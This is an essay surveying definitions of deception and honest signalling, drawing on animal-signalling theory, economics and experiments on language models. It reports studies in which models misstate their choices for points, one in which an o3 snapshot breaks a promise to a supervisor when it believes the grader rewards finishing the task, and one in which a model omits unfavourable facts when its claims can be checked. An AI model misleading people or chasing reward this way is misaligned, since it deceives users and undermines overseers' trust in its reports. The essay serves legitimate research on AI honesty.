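*AI Deception* adds three observable marks of strategic behaviour to separate deception from errors that happen to benefit the sender. The signal becomes more likely as it benefits the sender more, which experimenters can check by varying the stake. It recurs in similar contexts and strengthens over time. It also measurably changes what the receiver believes and does, and the sender gains as a result. For example, a model that invents a single academic reference and impresses a user has made an error with a fortunate outcome. The survey calls it deception if the model keeps inventing references, does so more often where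 readers reward them, and changes readers' decisions by it. These marks are more useful than condition (i) alone, since almost any reply that pleases a user has some potential, indirect benefit for the model or its developer.

### Statements that are true but misleading

Suppose the assistant says "There are only two pairs left on the shelf", which is true, and does not mention the 200 in the warehouse. This is deception under Searcy and Nowicki's definition, although it would not be under a definition that required a false statement. Their clause 2(b) takes the meaning of a signal from the response it makes appropriate, and hurrying is appropriate only if the boots are about to sell out, which they are not. The statement is also deceptive by Fallis and Lewis's test if, for example, it raises the customer's estimate of the chance that the boots will sell out that day from 10% to 60%, because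 that moves her estimate away from the truth.

This way of reading a signal works well for meerkats, which respond to alarm calls in similar ways, but customers can interpret the same statement differently. One may take "two on the shelf" as a reason to hurry, while another asks about the warehouse. The definition doesn't specify whose reading determines what the statement means, and a sender could fairly object to being judged by the most careless one. A natural choice is the typical customer's reading, which researchers could find by surveying a sample of customers.

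The definitions also disagree about silence. When the assistant does not correct the old website banner, the customer's estimate does not change. Fallis and Lewis would say the assistant has kept her in the dark, which may be sneaky but is not deception. Kenton and colleagues count it as deception because they expect an assistant to cooperate.

### Do models mislead more when it pays?

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* reports an experiment with 18 models playing a game called Matching Pennies. The model secretly chose A or B and wrote a message to another player, who would then choose A or B. If the choices matched, the model would earn 20 points, and if they differed, the other player would earn 20. The prompt told the model to earn as many points for itself as possible and did not mention deception. A model that had chosen A could gain by announcing B, since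 a trusting player would pick A to differ.

Each model played 144 times in each condition. A language model classified the messages, and so did a human rater who did not know the conditions. A second person settled most of their disagreements. A trial counted as misrepresentation only if the message explicitly named the option the model had not chosen.

The experiment then removed the reasons for lying one at a time. When every outcome was worth zero points, 11 of the 18 models misrepresented their choice significantly less often than in the original game. The number was also 11 when the other player had chosen before the message arrived, so a lie could achieve nothing. After a statistical correction for the number of comparisons, the effect of changing the payoffs remained significant in four models. A reminder that lying is morally wrong reduced misrepresentation in eight.

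Only four models misrepresented more in Matching Pennies than in Stag Hunt, a game in which both players can get the top score by cooperating. This may be because lying had some use in Stag Hunt too. In 244 Stag Hunt trials a model announced the cooperative option and then took the safe one, while in 66 it announced the safe option and then took the cooperative one. Announcing cooperation may have been a way to get the other player to cooperate without the risk of relying on it.

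These results are decent evidence for the first of *AI Deception*'s marks, that misleading signals become more frequent when they benefit the sender. Models that did better on a test of causal reasoning also responded more to the difference between real and zero payoffs (a correlation of 0.57), and two models trained to reason at length misrepresented far more in the competitive game than closely related models without that training. But many of the models are now old, including GPT-3.5 and the Claude 3 family, and all of them had instructions to pursue their own points.

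The experiment does not test the mark concerning effects on the receiver, because no person read the messages and made a choice. The paper instead assumes a trusting reader, and this assumption matters because misrepresentation in Matching Pennies peaked at about 50%. A reader who knew that half of the messages were false would learn nothing from them, and by Fallis and Lewis's measure would not be misled. The messages could deceive only someone who trusted them too much, as people used to helpful chatbots might.

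### What counts as a benefit to a model

In Matching Pennies, the prompt supplied points as the goal, whereas Kenton and colleagues had training reward in mind. After training, reward may affect the model only through the habits it left behind, or the model may have learned to work out what would score well and to aim for that.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader prefers. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. To change the model's beliefs about the grader, they trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty, while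 the other's switched the two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The documents had to describe a grader and another party who wanted opposite things, so that the model could satisfy only one of them. In preliminary trials, models that learned what one authority wanted often inferred that others wanted it too, so a change in behaviour might have been meant to please users or developers rather than the grader.

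Højmark and colleagues applied this method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A separate model trained to cheat on tests also became much more sensitive to the grader's preferences about coding style. Its behaviour shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

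In the late snapshot, changing what the model expected to be rewarded changed whether it kept its word, so expected reward was a benefit in a stronger sense than the functional definition requires. The finding applies to unfinished models on a narrow set of tasks, and Højmark and colleagues stress that a model may seek reward in coding but not in conversation. They also cannot rule out that something else in the documents favoured one side.

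The experiment also exposes a gap in Kenton and colleagues' definition. The documents were fiction, so a model that broke its promise in order to please the grader might have earned no reward. If benefit means reward received, a model that misleads someone because it wrongly expects a reward has made an error but has not deceived anyone. Counting expected reward too would be better, but that requires evidence about what the model expects.

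### The case for requiring intention

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception more simply, as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. This definition excludes accidents without relying on whether the deceiver benefits. It also covers people who deceive and gain nothing by it. Fallis and Lewis concede that their framework may miss such cases, although they think they are rare. Intention also helps predict behaviour. If a shop bans the phrase "only two left", an assistant that has merely picked up the phrase will stop misleading customers, but one that aims to make them think stock is low will find another way to suggest it.

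The difficulty is finding out what a model intends. Some researchers treat the reasoning a model writes before its answer as evidence of its beliefs and intentions, but *AI Deception* points to doubts about whether that text reflects either. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that it is at least incomplete. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30–32% of cases and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so they must have taken some of those actions without mentioning the grader.

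If manipulation required intention, a kind of system that shops might easily build would also not count as manipulative. An assistant could learn from sales data that "only two left" sells boots, without representing what customers believe. It would not intend to mislead customers, but they would be just as misled. The functional definition is the better guide for deciding whether to stop that assistant. Intention matters more for judging what a model might do next. Experiments that change a model's beliefs and observe what it does, like Højmark and colleagues', may reveal more about its intentions than its written reasoning does.

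### Honesty as giving reasons for trust

*Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) offers an alternative that starts from honesty. It defines an act as honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. Objective reasons are those a fully informed, well-meaning bystander would consider, so winning trust by a trick does not count.

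They illustrate the need for this with an example from the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with Valentino the night before. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues explain such cases through the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, which require speakers to be informative, relevant and clear as well as truthful. They add a requirement to consider what is at stake for the listener. Suppose an assistant knows that its stock records are often wrong, and that a customer about to drive two hours to the shop would not rely on them if she knew this. The assistant should tell her.

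Unlike functional deception, this account does not require the sender to benefit or the listener to lose. It also allows a lie to be dishonest yet justified, such as one told to a murderer looking for a victim, and whether a false message breaches trust depends on the activity. A bluff made as a move in poker does not breach trust, because the players have agreed to a game that includes bluffing. The false messages in Matching Pennies might be acceptable for the same reason, in which case they would be weak evidence of how a model treats someone who has asked it for advice.

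Intention still matters on this view, however. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues imagine a woman who is helpful and truthful to a victim so that she can steal his money later. Each helpful act seems to be a reason to trust her, but is actually a reason to distrust her because it is part of her plan. Anyone judging an AI system by this standard would need to know whether its helpful answers serve some further purpose, and a single conversation will rarely show that.

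The account also requires agreement about the system's role. Customers expect different things from a salesperson and an independent adviser, and a shopping assistant may look like both. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that the norms of honesty for AI systems are unclear because their social roles are so unclear. They also hold that trust, unlike mere reliance, is appropriate only toward something it makes sense to treat as a person. If the shopping assistant is just a tool, the customer who bought the boots can call it unreliable but not dishonest, although it has still deceived her by Searcy and Nowicki's definition.

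## The view that honesty requires a cost to cheating

A third view of honest influence holds that a signal stays honest when senders who faked it would lose more than they gained. An online shop that sells more boots by falsely announcing "only two left" has a reason to keep doing so as long as it loses nothing by the lie. Biologists came to this view slowly, because for decades most of them thought that honest signals had to be costly to send.

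### From handicaps to the cost of cheating

Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that peahens can trust a peacock's train because it is a burden. A male who survives with a large one must be in good condition. Zahavi called such signals handicaps. He thought the waste itself proved the animal's condition, since only an animal with plenty to spare can waste some of it. According to *The Handicap Principle*, a critical history of the idea, he applied it to every kind of communication, including human language and signals between the cells of a single body.

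Critics found it odd that natural selection should favour waste, and the idea remained controversial until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model that seemed to confirm it. In the model, a male of quality *q*, a number between 0 and 1, displays at level *s* and survives with probability *q*ˢ. Raising the display from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of survival from 100% to 80% for a male of quality 0.8, and to 20% for a male of quality 0.2. Females respond to larger displays, so every male gains matings by displaying more, but a low-quality male soon loses more than he gains. Each male therefore does best with a display that matches his quality. Grafen concluded that a character which signals quality "must be a handicap", a line that *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* quotes in describing how the principle gained its influence.

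Számadó and colleagues think that Grafen misread his own model. In the model, the poor male holds back because the extra display would cost him more than the extra matings are worth. He therefore stays honest because of the marginal cost of deception, meaning the added cost of moving from the honest display to a false one, rather than the total cost of the honest display. They make the same point about Charles Godfray's model of chicks begging their parents for food. A given amount of begging costs every chick the same in that model, and honesty lasts because food is worth more to a hungry chick than to a well-fed one.

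Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, had already shown how far the cost of honesty and the cost of deception can come apart. In their simplest example, *q* is the sender's true quality and *s* is the quality it signals. The cost of the signal, *D*, is

*D* = 0 if *s* ≤ *q*

*D* = ∞ if *s* > *q*

Signalling up to one's true quality costs nothing and exaggerating is fatal, so every sender signals its exact quality at no cost. Real costs don't jump from zero to infinity, but Lachmann and colleagues proved that honest signals can also cost almost nothing when the cost curve is smooth, as long as it rises steeply just above the honest level. Honest displays are costly in Grafen's model only because the formula *q*ˢ makes every display costly. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar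 and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to a general class of models and showed that an honest signal can even have a negative cost, meaning the sender would benefit from producing it even if nobody responded.

Researchers should therefore test a signal by altering it so that it exaggerates, then measuring what the sender loses. Measuring the cost to honest senders reveals little, because a stable honest signal can have any cost.

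Costly signalling still has defenders, although they don't all defend the same idea. Számadó and colleagues list a 2021 work by Searcy and Nowicki among those that still cite the handicap principle. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, keeps the name "costly signalling theory" but applies it to the costs of sending deceptive signals, either from producing them or from being punished afterwards. Számadó and colleagues hold a close view, so this part of the dispute is mostly about the name.

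Economists have a more substantial reason to keep the older idea. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers cannot observe ability, so able workers themselves have to make an effort to prove theirs, one that would not be worthwhile for less able workers. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses a version of this model to study job applications.

Lachmann and colleagues also expect some honest signals to be costly, and they contrast peacocks with sparrows to explain which. A peahen cannot check a male's genes before she mates with him, so she can rely only on a train that low-quality males cannot produce. A male sparrow signals his fighting ability with a black bib that costs almost nothing to grow. Rivals can test the claim by starting a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs overstate their strength. Low-cost signals should therefore be enough where signaller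 and receiver share interests or where the receiver can check the claim. They expect people to rely on costly signals in one-off encounters, for claims that nobody can verify, and where a liar would gain more than any likely punishment would take away.

### A game with two types of sender

A small invented game shows how a penalty can keep senders honest although honest senders pay nothing. Senders are either strong or weak, and any of them can claim to be strong for free. A weak sender gains 5 if the receiver believes the claim. If the receiver catches the lie, the sender pays 20, and for simplicity it keeps the 5 as well. Let *p* be the chance that the receiver catches a lie. A false claim then earns, on average,

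5 − 20*p*

With a 10% chance of being caught, a weak sender who lies about being strong gains 3 on average, but with a 40% chance the sender loses 3. The break-even point is 25%. Above that, weak senders do best to admit that they are weak, so every claim of strength is true. Strong senders lose nothing by making the claim, because the penalty applies only to lies and no one is lying any more.

In general, *p* has to exceed the gain from lying divided by the penalty. If the penalty were only 4, liars would still gain even if receivers caught every one of them.

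Honest senders start to incur losses again when receivers make mistakes. If checks wrongly convict a strong sender 10% of the time, that sender loses 2 on average for each true claim. Lachmann and colleagues found the same effect in their own models. If sparrows often misread each other's bibs, damaging fights will be common even when every bib is honest. They argue that penalties therefore favour precise signals, and that language is well suited to penalties because it is precise.

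### What receivers pay to check

The game assumes a fixed chance of catching a liar, but receivers choose how often to check, and checking takes effort. Dawkins and Guilford (1991) made this objection to Grafen and Zahavi in *The corruption of honest signalling*. A red deer stag can learn a rival's strength only by roaring at full rate until both may be exhausted. Female sage grouse prefer males that attend the display ground regularly, and a female has to keep returning to find out which ones do.

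When the burden of a full assessment outweighs the value of the extra information, receivers do better to accept a less reliable signal that is easier to assess. Dawkins and Guilford expect many animal signals to be of this kind, with a steady minority of cheats. Predators, for example, don't taste every insect with warning colours, which allows a few harmless mimics to survive. Cheating stays rare because occasional checks, which Dawkins and Guilford call probing, become more worthwhile as cheats become more common.

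The two-type game can include checking by the receiver. Suppose a check lowers the receiver's payoff by 1 and always reveals the truth, while believing a false claim lowers it by 10. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 10% of claims are false. If every sender is honest, the receiver does better to stop checking, but once it stops, senders can gain by lying. These incentives balance when 10% of claims are false and the receiver checks 25% of them.

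A heavier penalty does not make claims more truthful at this balance. If the penalty rises from 20 to 50, receivers can cut their checks to 10% of claims and still leave liars with nothing to gain, but one claim in ten is still false. Lowering the cost of a check to 0.5 reduces the share of false claims to 5%. A regulator that commits to checking a fixed share of claims can also do better than ordinary receivers, because it keeps checking when lies become rare.

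People who use chatbots also have to choose whether to check what they are told. Someone who asks ten questions in an evening is unlikely to look up all ten answers, and may be right not to. Dawkins and Guilford would expect her to check when more is at stake. They cite evidence that birds respect each other's plumage badges more when food is scattered than when it lies in a clump worth fighting over.

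Animals also avoid repeated checking by remembering earlier results. Hens fight when they first meet and then keep to the resulting pecking order. This works only while the facts stay the same. Stags' condition changes fast during the breeding season, so they have to keep testing each other. Similarly, a user who checked a chatbot's answers last month may be relying on an out-of-date result if the developer has since changed the model.

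### Cheap talk

Sometimes nobody can check a claim and nobody punishes a false one. Economists call messages cheap talk if they cost nothing to send and commit nobody to anything. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information cheap talk can convey when the sender and receiver want somewhat different things. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the simplest version of Crawford and Sobel's model.

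Suppose that a customer asks an insurer's AI assistant how much cover she needs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right amount, *ω*, is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and only the assistant knows it. After reading the assistant's message, she buys an amount *a*. The payoffs are

customer: −(*a* − *ω*)²

assistant: −(*a* − *ω* − *b*)²

The customer does best when she buys exactly *ω*. The assistant wants her to buy *ω* + *b*, where *b* is called its bias.

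Exact honesty cannot last if both sides keep adjusting. If the customer believed every figure, the assistant would add *b* to it. She would learn to subtract *b*, and the assistant would then add more. A vaguer message can survive, in which the assistant reveals only which of several intervals contains *ω* and the customer buys the amount in the middle of it. For a bias of 0.05, there can be at most three intervals:

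| Message | True need | Customer buys |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

Suppose she needs 0.10, so the assistant wants her to buy 0.15. If it truthfully sends "low", she buys about 0.08 less than it wants. If it exaggerates and sends "medium", she buys 0.15 more than it wants, so it tells the truth.

Each interval has to be 4*b* longer than the one below it, which limits how many can fit. The maximum number of intervals, *N*, is the largest whole number for which

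2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1

With *b* = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so at most three intervals are possible. When *b* is 0.25 or more, not even two are possible, and the customer can learn nothing from the assistant's messages. These are upper limits, since it is also always stable for the assistant to send meaningless messages and the customer to ignore them.

Cheap talk is a problem for Zahavi's principle because some messages are honest even though they cost nothing to send. It fits the later view better, because an assistant that exaggerates does face a cost: the customer buys more than even the assistant wants. This cost no longer deters exaggeration once the bias is large. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* uses a mathematical model to show that honest, low-cost signals can also evolve between animals with conflicting interests if they interact repeatedly,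 and gives the example of calls among female rhesus macaques.

### Language models as senders

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender in this game. Each model received the true state, its own bias and the payoff rule, and then sent one short message. The experiment covered five levels of bias, with 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt, and produced 39,569 messages. Some prompts told the model to maximise its own payoff, while others stressed honesty. The receiver was a statistical program trained on a sample of messages and true states to estimate the state from a message.

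The table compares the results with the most informative pattern that Crawford and Sobel's theory allows. Informativeness runs from 0 (messages reveal nothing) to 1 (messages fully reveal the state). The measured figures exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Informativeness in theory | Informativeness measured |
|---|---|---|---|
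| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed much more than the theory predicts, because they usually reported the state plus their bias, *ω* + *b*. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. The receiver program learned to subtract the bias, so the exaggeration did not raise the models' payoffs. Whether the prompt stressed payoff or honesty made little difference.

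These messages were informative but arguably not honest. A customer who believed the stated number would buy *ω* + *b*, the amount that maximizes the assistant's payoff. The receiver program avoided this because it had learned from many messages whose true states it knew, and few people who ask a chatbot for advice have such a record.

Lack of skill does not fully explain the models' failure to use intervals. When a prompt stated how many intervals the theory allows, the four models trained to reason at length named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other four almost never did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues rescored the wording of the messages after their first analysis missed much of this, because the software had read labels such as "Interval 7" as the number 7. Vagueness usually left the models worse off, since it made the receiver's estimates less accurate without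 raising them. The experiment therefore cannot show what these models would do when vagueness benefits them.

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, studied senders whose claims a receiver can sometimes check. In their game, MixTalk, one model (the sender) is given 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car and describes them to a second model (the receiver), which has to estimate them all. Half of the facts are checkable. The receiver pays for each check and can make two to four in the small version of the game, or three to eight in the large one. The sender pays a fee for each fact it states and a heavy penalty if a check contradicts it. Five models played both roles, and each pairing played 90 times.

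The penalty restrained some senders more than others. In the small version, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 for misstating checkable facts and 0.21 for misstating uncheckable ones, where 0 means fully accurate. Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 0.20 and 0.29 for the same measures. Gemini-3-Flash misstated checkable facts slightly more than uncheckable ones, and GPT-4.1-mini misstated nothing. Kimi's false claims helped make it the best sender in the small version, but in the large version receivers caught it more often and Grok-4.1-Fast overtook it.

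Mahmud and colleagues then replayed the contest between Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver under two other sets of rules. When they removed the checks and the fee for making claims, Grok made far more false statements about both checkable and uncheckable facts. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about any fact that Grok mentioned, Grok largely stopped lying and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with automatic checks and least accurate with none.

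This is fairly direct evidence that a cost of cheating can change what a language model says, and that the model may start omitting information instead, which the penalty doesn't cover. However, the evidence comes from one pair of models, and Mahmud and colleagues removed the fee and the checks together, so either could have caused some of the change.

The results also show how much checking can reduce a receiver's payoff. In the small version, GPT-4.1-mini was nearly as accurate as the best receiver, scoring 0.83 against 0.86, but it lost 1.03 to checks and ended with an average payoff of −0.20. GPT-5-mini reached the same accuracy, lost 0.28 to checks and ended with 0.56.

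### What a lie costs a model, a developer or a deployer

In the two-type game, the penalty falls on the sender who lied. An AI system's message may have several senders, and a penalty that hurts one of them may not affect the others.

A model loses nothing when a user catches it in a lie, unless the episode is used in training. Suppose a convincing false answer raises the training reward by 5, and graders subtract 20 when they spot it. If graders spot fewer than a quarter of these answers, training makes false answers more common. If they spot more than a quarter, training makes false answers rarer on the whole, but it still rewards any kind of falsehood that graders spot less than a quarter of the time. Training can therefore favour lies that are harder to detect, which is one way an arms race can begin.

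The prospect of retraining could deter a model from lying only if the model wanted to keep its present habits and expected to lose them if someone discovered the lie. Retraining a model with no such aims would correct its behavior without acting as a deterrent.

A developer whose model misleads people mainly risks damage to its reputation, the expense of retraining and legal liability. Marsili explains that gossip makes reputation a strong incentive among people, because a single lie can affect how a whole community treats the liar. In principle, reputation should also be a strong incentive for the developer of a widely used model, since one user can publicize a false answer from the model and put off many others.

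But people condemn lies more than honest mistakes, and a developer can present almost any false answer as a mistake. Marsili describes a similar excuse on social media, where people who repost a false claim can say it wasn't theirs. A business that deploys another company's model has the same excuse. The shop can blame the developer for what its assistant said about the boots, and the developer can blame the shop's instructions.

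Liability depends on the same arithmetic as the two-type game. If a misleading sales line earns a shop an extra $2 per customer and one customer in 10,000 successfully sues, each successful suit has to cost the shop more than $20,000 to make the line unprofitable. Customers who never learn that the warehouse was full will not sue.

People also punish falsehoods selectively. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a dealer selling a car that does 20 miles per gallon. If the dealer says it does 30, the buyer will be angry when she learns the truth, and may sue or warn her friends. If the dealer says 10, the claim is just as false, but she has no reason to complain. Flattery from a chatbot is likely to escape punishment for a similar reason. A user who learns that an assistant overpraised his poem may be disappointed, but he has less to complain about than someone who bought the wrong car.

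The penalty for being wrong also affects how people interpret confidence. As Marsili notes, someone who speaks with certainty is more persuasive than someone who hedges, but loses more reputation if the claim is false. A colleague's confidence is therefore some evidence that a claim is true. A chatbot's confident tone is such evidence only if its training penalised confident errors more than hedged ones.

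### When good writing becomes cheap

Lachmann and colleagues point out that when a signal's honesty depends on the cost of producing it, that cost tends to disappear over time, because senders benefit from any easier way to produce the same signal. Penalties for cheating last longer, because only receivers can reduce them and they have little reason to. Careful writing used to work as a signal because it took time, but language models have removed most of that cost.

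Galdin and Silbert examined the effect on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal for a coding job matched the job description. Before language models were widely used, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who wrote more tailored proposals were also more likely to complete the job. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took more effort were, if anything, less tailored.

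To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market from the earlier data, then simulated it with written proposals that reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures do not measure what happened in the real market.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured what happened on the same website after it introduced the AI tool in April 2023. They analysed more than 5 million cover letters for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. The correlation between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who still wrote their own lost much of the benefit of tailoring them. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation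 with being contacted rose by 22%. That probably favours established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs, but caution that longer-term effects may differ.

Employers on Freelancer.com therefore adjusted quickly, but most people who read messages do not seem to have done so. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a friend, a nanny job application, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT had written all four. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and diligence, and Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings into a standardised score.

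| What participants learned about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it without AI | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| It might be AI-generated or might not | 0.13 |
| AI generated all of it | −0.94 |

People who knew nothing about the email's origin rated Alex as highly as people who believed Alex had written every word. Even those whom the researchers had reminded about AI rated Alex as if there were only about a 19% chance that AI had written the email. Yet 46% of participants said they had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

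A second experiment seven months later gave the same result with 654 people and new kinds of message, including a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that participants who knew nothing about a message's origin assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer. Molnar wrote in The Conversation that frequent AI users were no more suspicious than people who never used it.

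These experiments measured what people thought of the sender, not whether they believed the message. The situations were also imaginary, and nobody lost anything by misjudging Alex. The employers on Freelancer.com were spending money and could see how the work turned out. Cui and colleagues found that tailoring lost more of its influence with employers who had recently hired in the same field than with inexperienced ones. This fits Dawkins and Guilford's argument that receivers put more effort into assessment when the information is worth more to them, but the studies differ in too many other ways to settle whether it is correct. Molnar told Dolan that the next experiments will test whether high stakes or bad personal experiences make people more suspicious.

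## The view that influence is honest only if it survives once people learn how it works

A fourth view holds that honest influence, unlike manipulation, still works on people who understand it. An online shop that falsely announces "only two left" may eventually lose by it, even if it faces no penalty, because customers who notice that the shop always says this will stop hurrying. If the announcement were accurate, learning how the shop counted its stock would give customers no reason to respond differently.

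### Manipulators and mind-readers

The idea comes from two papers by the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs. The first, *Animal Signals: Information or Manipulation?* (1978), challenged the assumption that animals signal to share information. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, explains the weakness of that assumption by comparing a fight to an auction, in which the animal willing to go furthest wins. If a threat display revealed how far an animal would go, its opponent could go slightly further every time. In 1979, Peter Caryl reviewed the evidence on birds and found few threat displays that led to an attack more than half the time. Later reviewers replied that the displays do predict attacks, though poorly.

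Dawkins and Krebs argued that when animals' interests conflict, exaggerated signals are attempts to make other animals act against their own interests. They thought these signals were more like advertising and propaganda than like people sharing information in conversation.

Their second paper, *Animal Signals: Mind-Reading and Manipulation* (1984), gave the receiver a larger role. Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, illustrates the argument with a dog that bares its teeth before it bites. An opponent that notices the teeth and runs away avoids injury, which Krebs and Dawkins called mind-reading. A weak dog can then scare off the mind-reader by baring its teeth with no intention of attacking, which they called manipulation. Opponents that are harder to scare now do better, so selection favours dogs that also growl, stare and raise their hair. In the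 resulting arms race, displays take more effort to produce and receivers become more sceptical.

Krebs and Dawkins expected the reverse where both sides want the same outcome. A honeybee that has found nectar benefits when her close relatives in the hive find it too. Because the relatives also benefit from responding, selection favours signals that take the least energy to produce but can still be detected. Krebs and Dawkins called these signals "conspiratorial whispers". Biologists may have overlooked many of them because they are much harder to notice than displays such as a stag's roar.

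### Noble's simulations

Krebs and Dawkins had no formal model of the arms race, so Noble built one. In his game, a sender knows a fact, such as whether there is food nearby, and can send a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and can respond. Each side loses points if it acts. If there is food and the receiver responds, each side gets a payoff, which may be negative. Noble showed that honest signalling is stable only if each side's payoff exceeds what it loses by signalling or responding.

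He then simulated 100 agents over 500 generations for every combination of whole-number payoffs from −5 to 5. Lasting communication evolved only where both sides gained. Where their interests conflicted, receivers stopped paying attention, so no arms race developed.

When Noble let the cost of signals vary, he found partial support for the 1984 paper. Signals were most expensive where the sender gained a lot and the receiver barely gained, and they became cheaper as the receiver's gain grew. He therefore predicted that chicks should beg more loudly from their fathers than from their mothers, because in many species a father is less certain that the chicks are his. Several changes to the game gave different results:

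| Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|
| Receivers have some other reason to respond readily, such as finding food with the same senses | Senders manipulate receivers, using the most costly signals |
| Receivers mutate at a tenth of the usual rate | Senders with a lot to gain manipulate receivers |
| Senders want a response whether or not there is food | Communication almost disappears |
| The same, but a false signal costs five times as much | Communication mostly recovers |

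The first two rows describe receivers that would lose too much by being sceptical and receivers that adapt slowly, and human users of AI may fit both descriptions. But Noble could not fully explain the result in the second row. His slow receivers ended up about as resistant, on average, as the fast ones, so the result was not simply due to too little time to adapt.

Hurd adds that the effort or risk a signal involves is a poor guide to how far interests conflict. A poisonous insect and a bird both benefit when the bird leaves the insect alone, yet the insect's colours are conspicuous. Birds competing for territory often use displays that take little effort or risk. By the same reasoning, an emphatic or effusive tone is weak evidence that a chatbot is manipulating anyone.

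### Deception that lasts

The main objection to this view is that deception can last indefinitely even when receivers have adapted to it as well as they can. Take the viceroy butterfly, which looks like the poisonous monarch, and suppose, as in the textbook version of the story, that viceroys are good to eat. A bird gains 3 by eating a viceroy and loses 1 by biting a monarch. If *m* is the share of these butterflies that are viceroys, a bird that attacks one at random gets, on average,

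3*m* − (1 − *m*) = 4*m* − 1

When 10% of the butterflies are viceroys, a bird loses 0.6 per attack on average, so it does best to leave them all alone. The viceroys then survive and multiply until they pass 25%, when attacking becomes worthwhile and the pattern no longer protects them. Their share should therefore settle near 25%. A bird that knew these odds perfectly could do no better than one that had learned them from experience. Viceroys have to stay fairly rare here because biting a monarch does the bird little harm. If it lost the bird 12, viceroys could make up 80% of the butterflies before attacking became worthwhile.

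Hurd makes a similar point with counterfeit money. If 5% of the $20 bills in a city are fake, a bill is worth $19 on average, and people will keep accepting bills at that value. He and Tom Getty prefer to call such signals ambiguous. In some bird flocks, about half of all alarm calls are false, but birds that flee anyway may have adjusted to the odds, like Fallis and Lewis's fireflies. Hurd writes that any evolutionarily stable system of signals is honest in that sense.

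But this sense of "honest" applies to the system, not to any one message. Someone who accepts a fake $20 bill has lost $20, even if it is sensible to accept bills in general. Stability shows that receivers have no better general policy, given the differences they can detect. It can't show whether a particular message is true, or whether its sender is exploiting the honesty of others. Instability doesn't show that a message is false either. A shop may truthfully announce that it has only two pairs left just as customers stop believing such announcements.

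*When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) analyses a game in which a sender reports a coin toss and gains only if the receiver ends up with the wrong answer. The share of liars grows while more than half of receivers believe the reports. Once more than half of senders lie, fewer receivers believe them, and when most receivers disbelieve the reports, a sender does better by telling the truth. In an infinitely large population, this cycle never ends.

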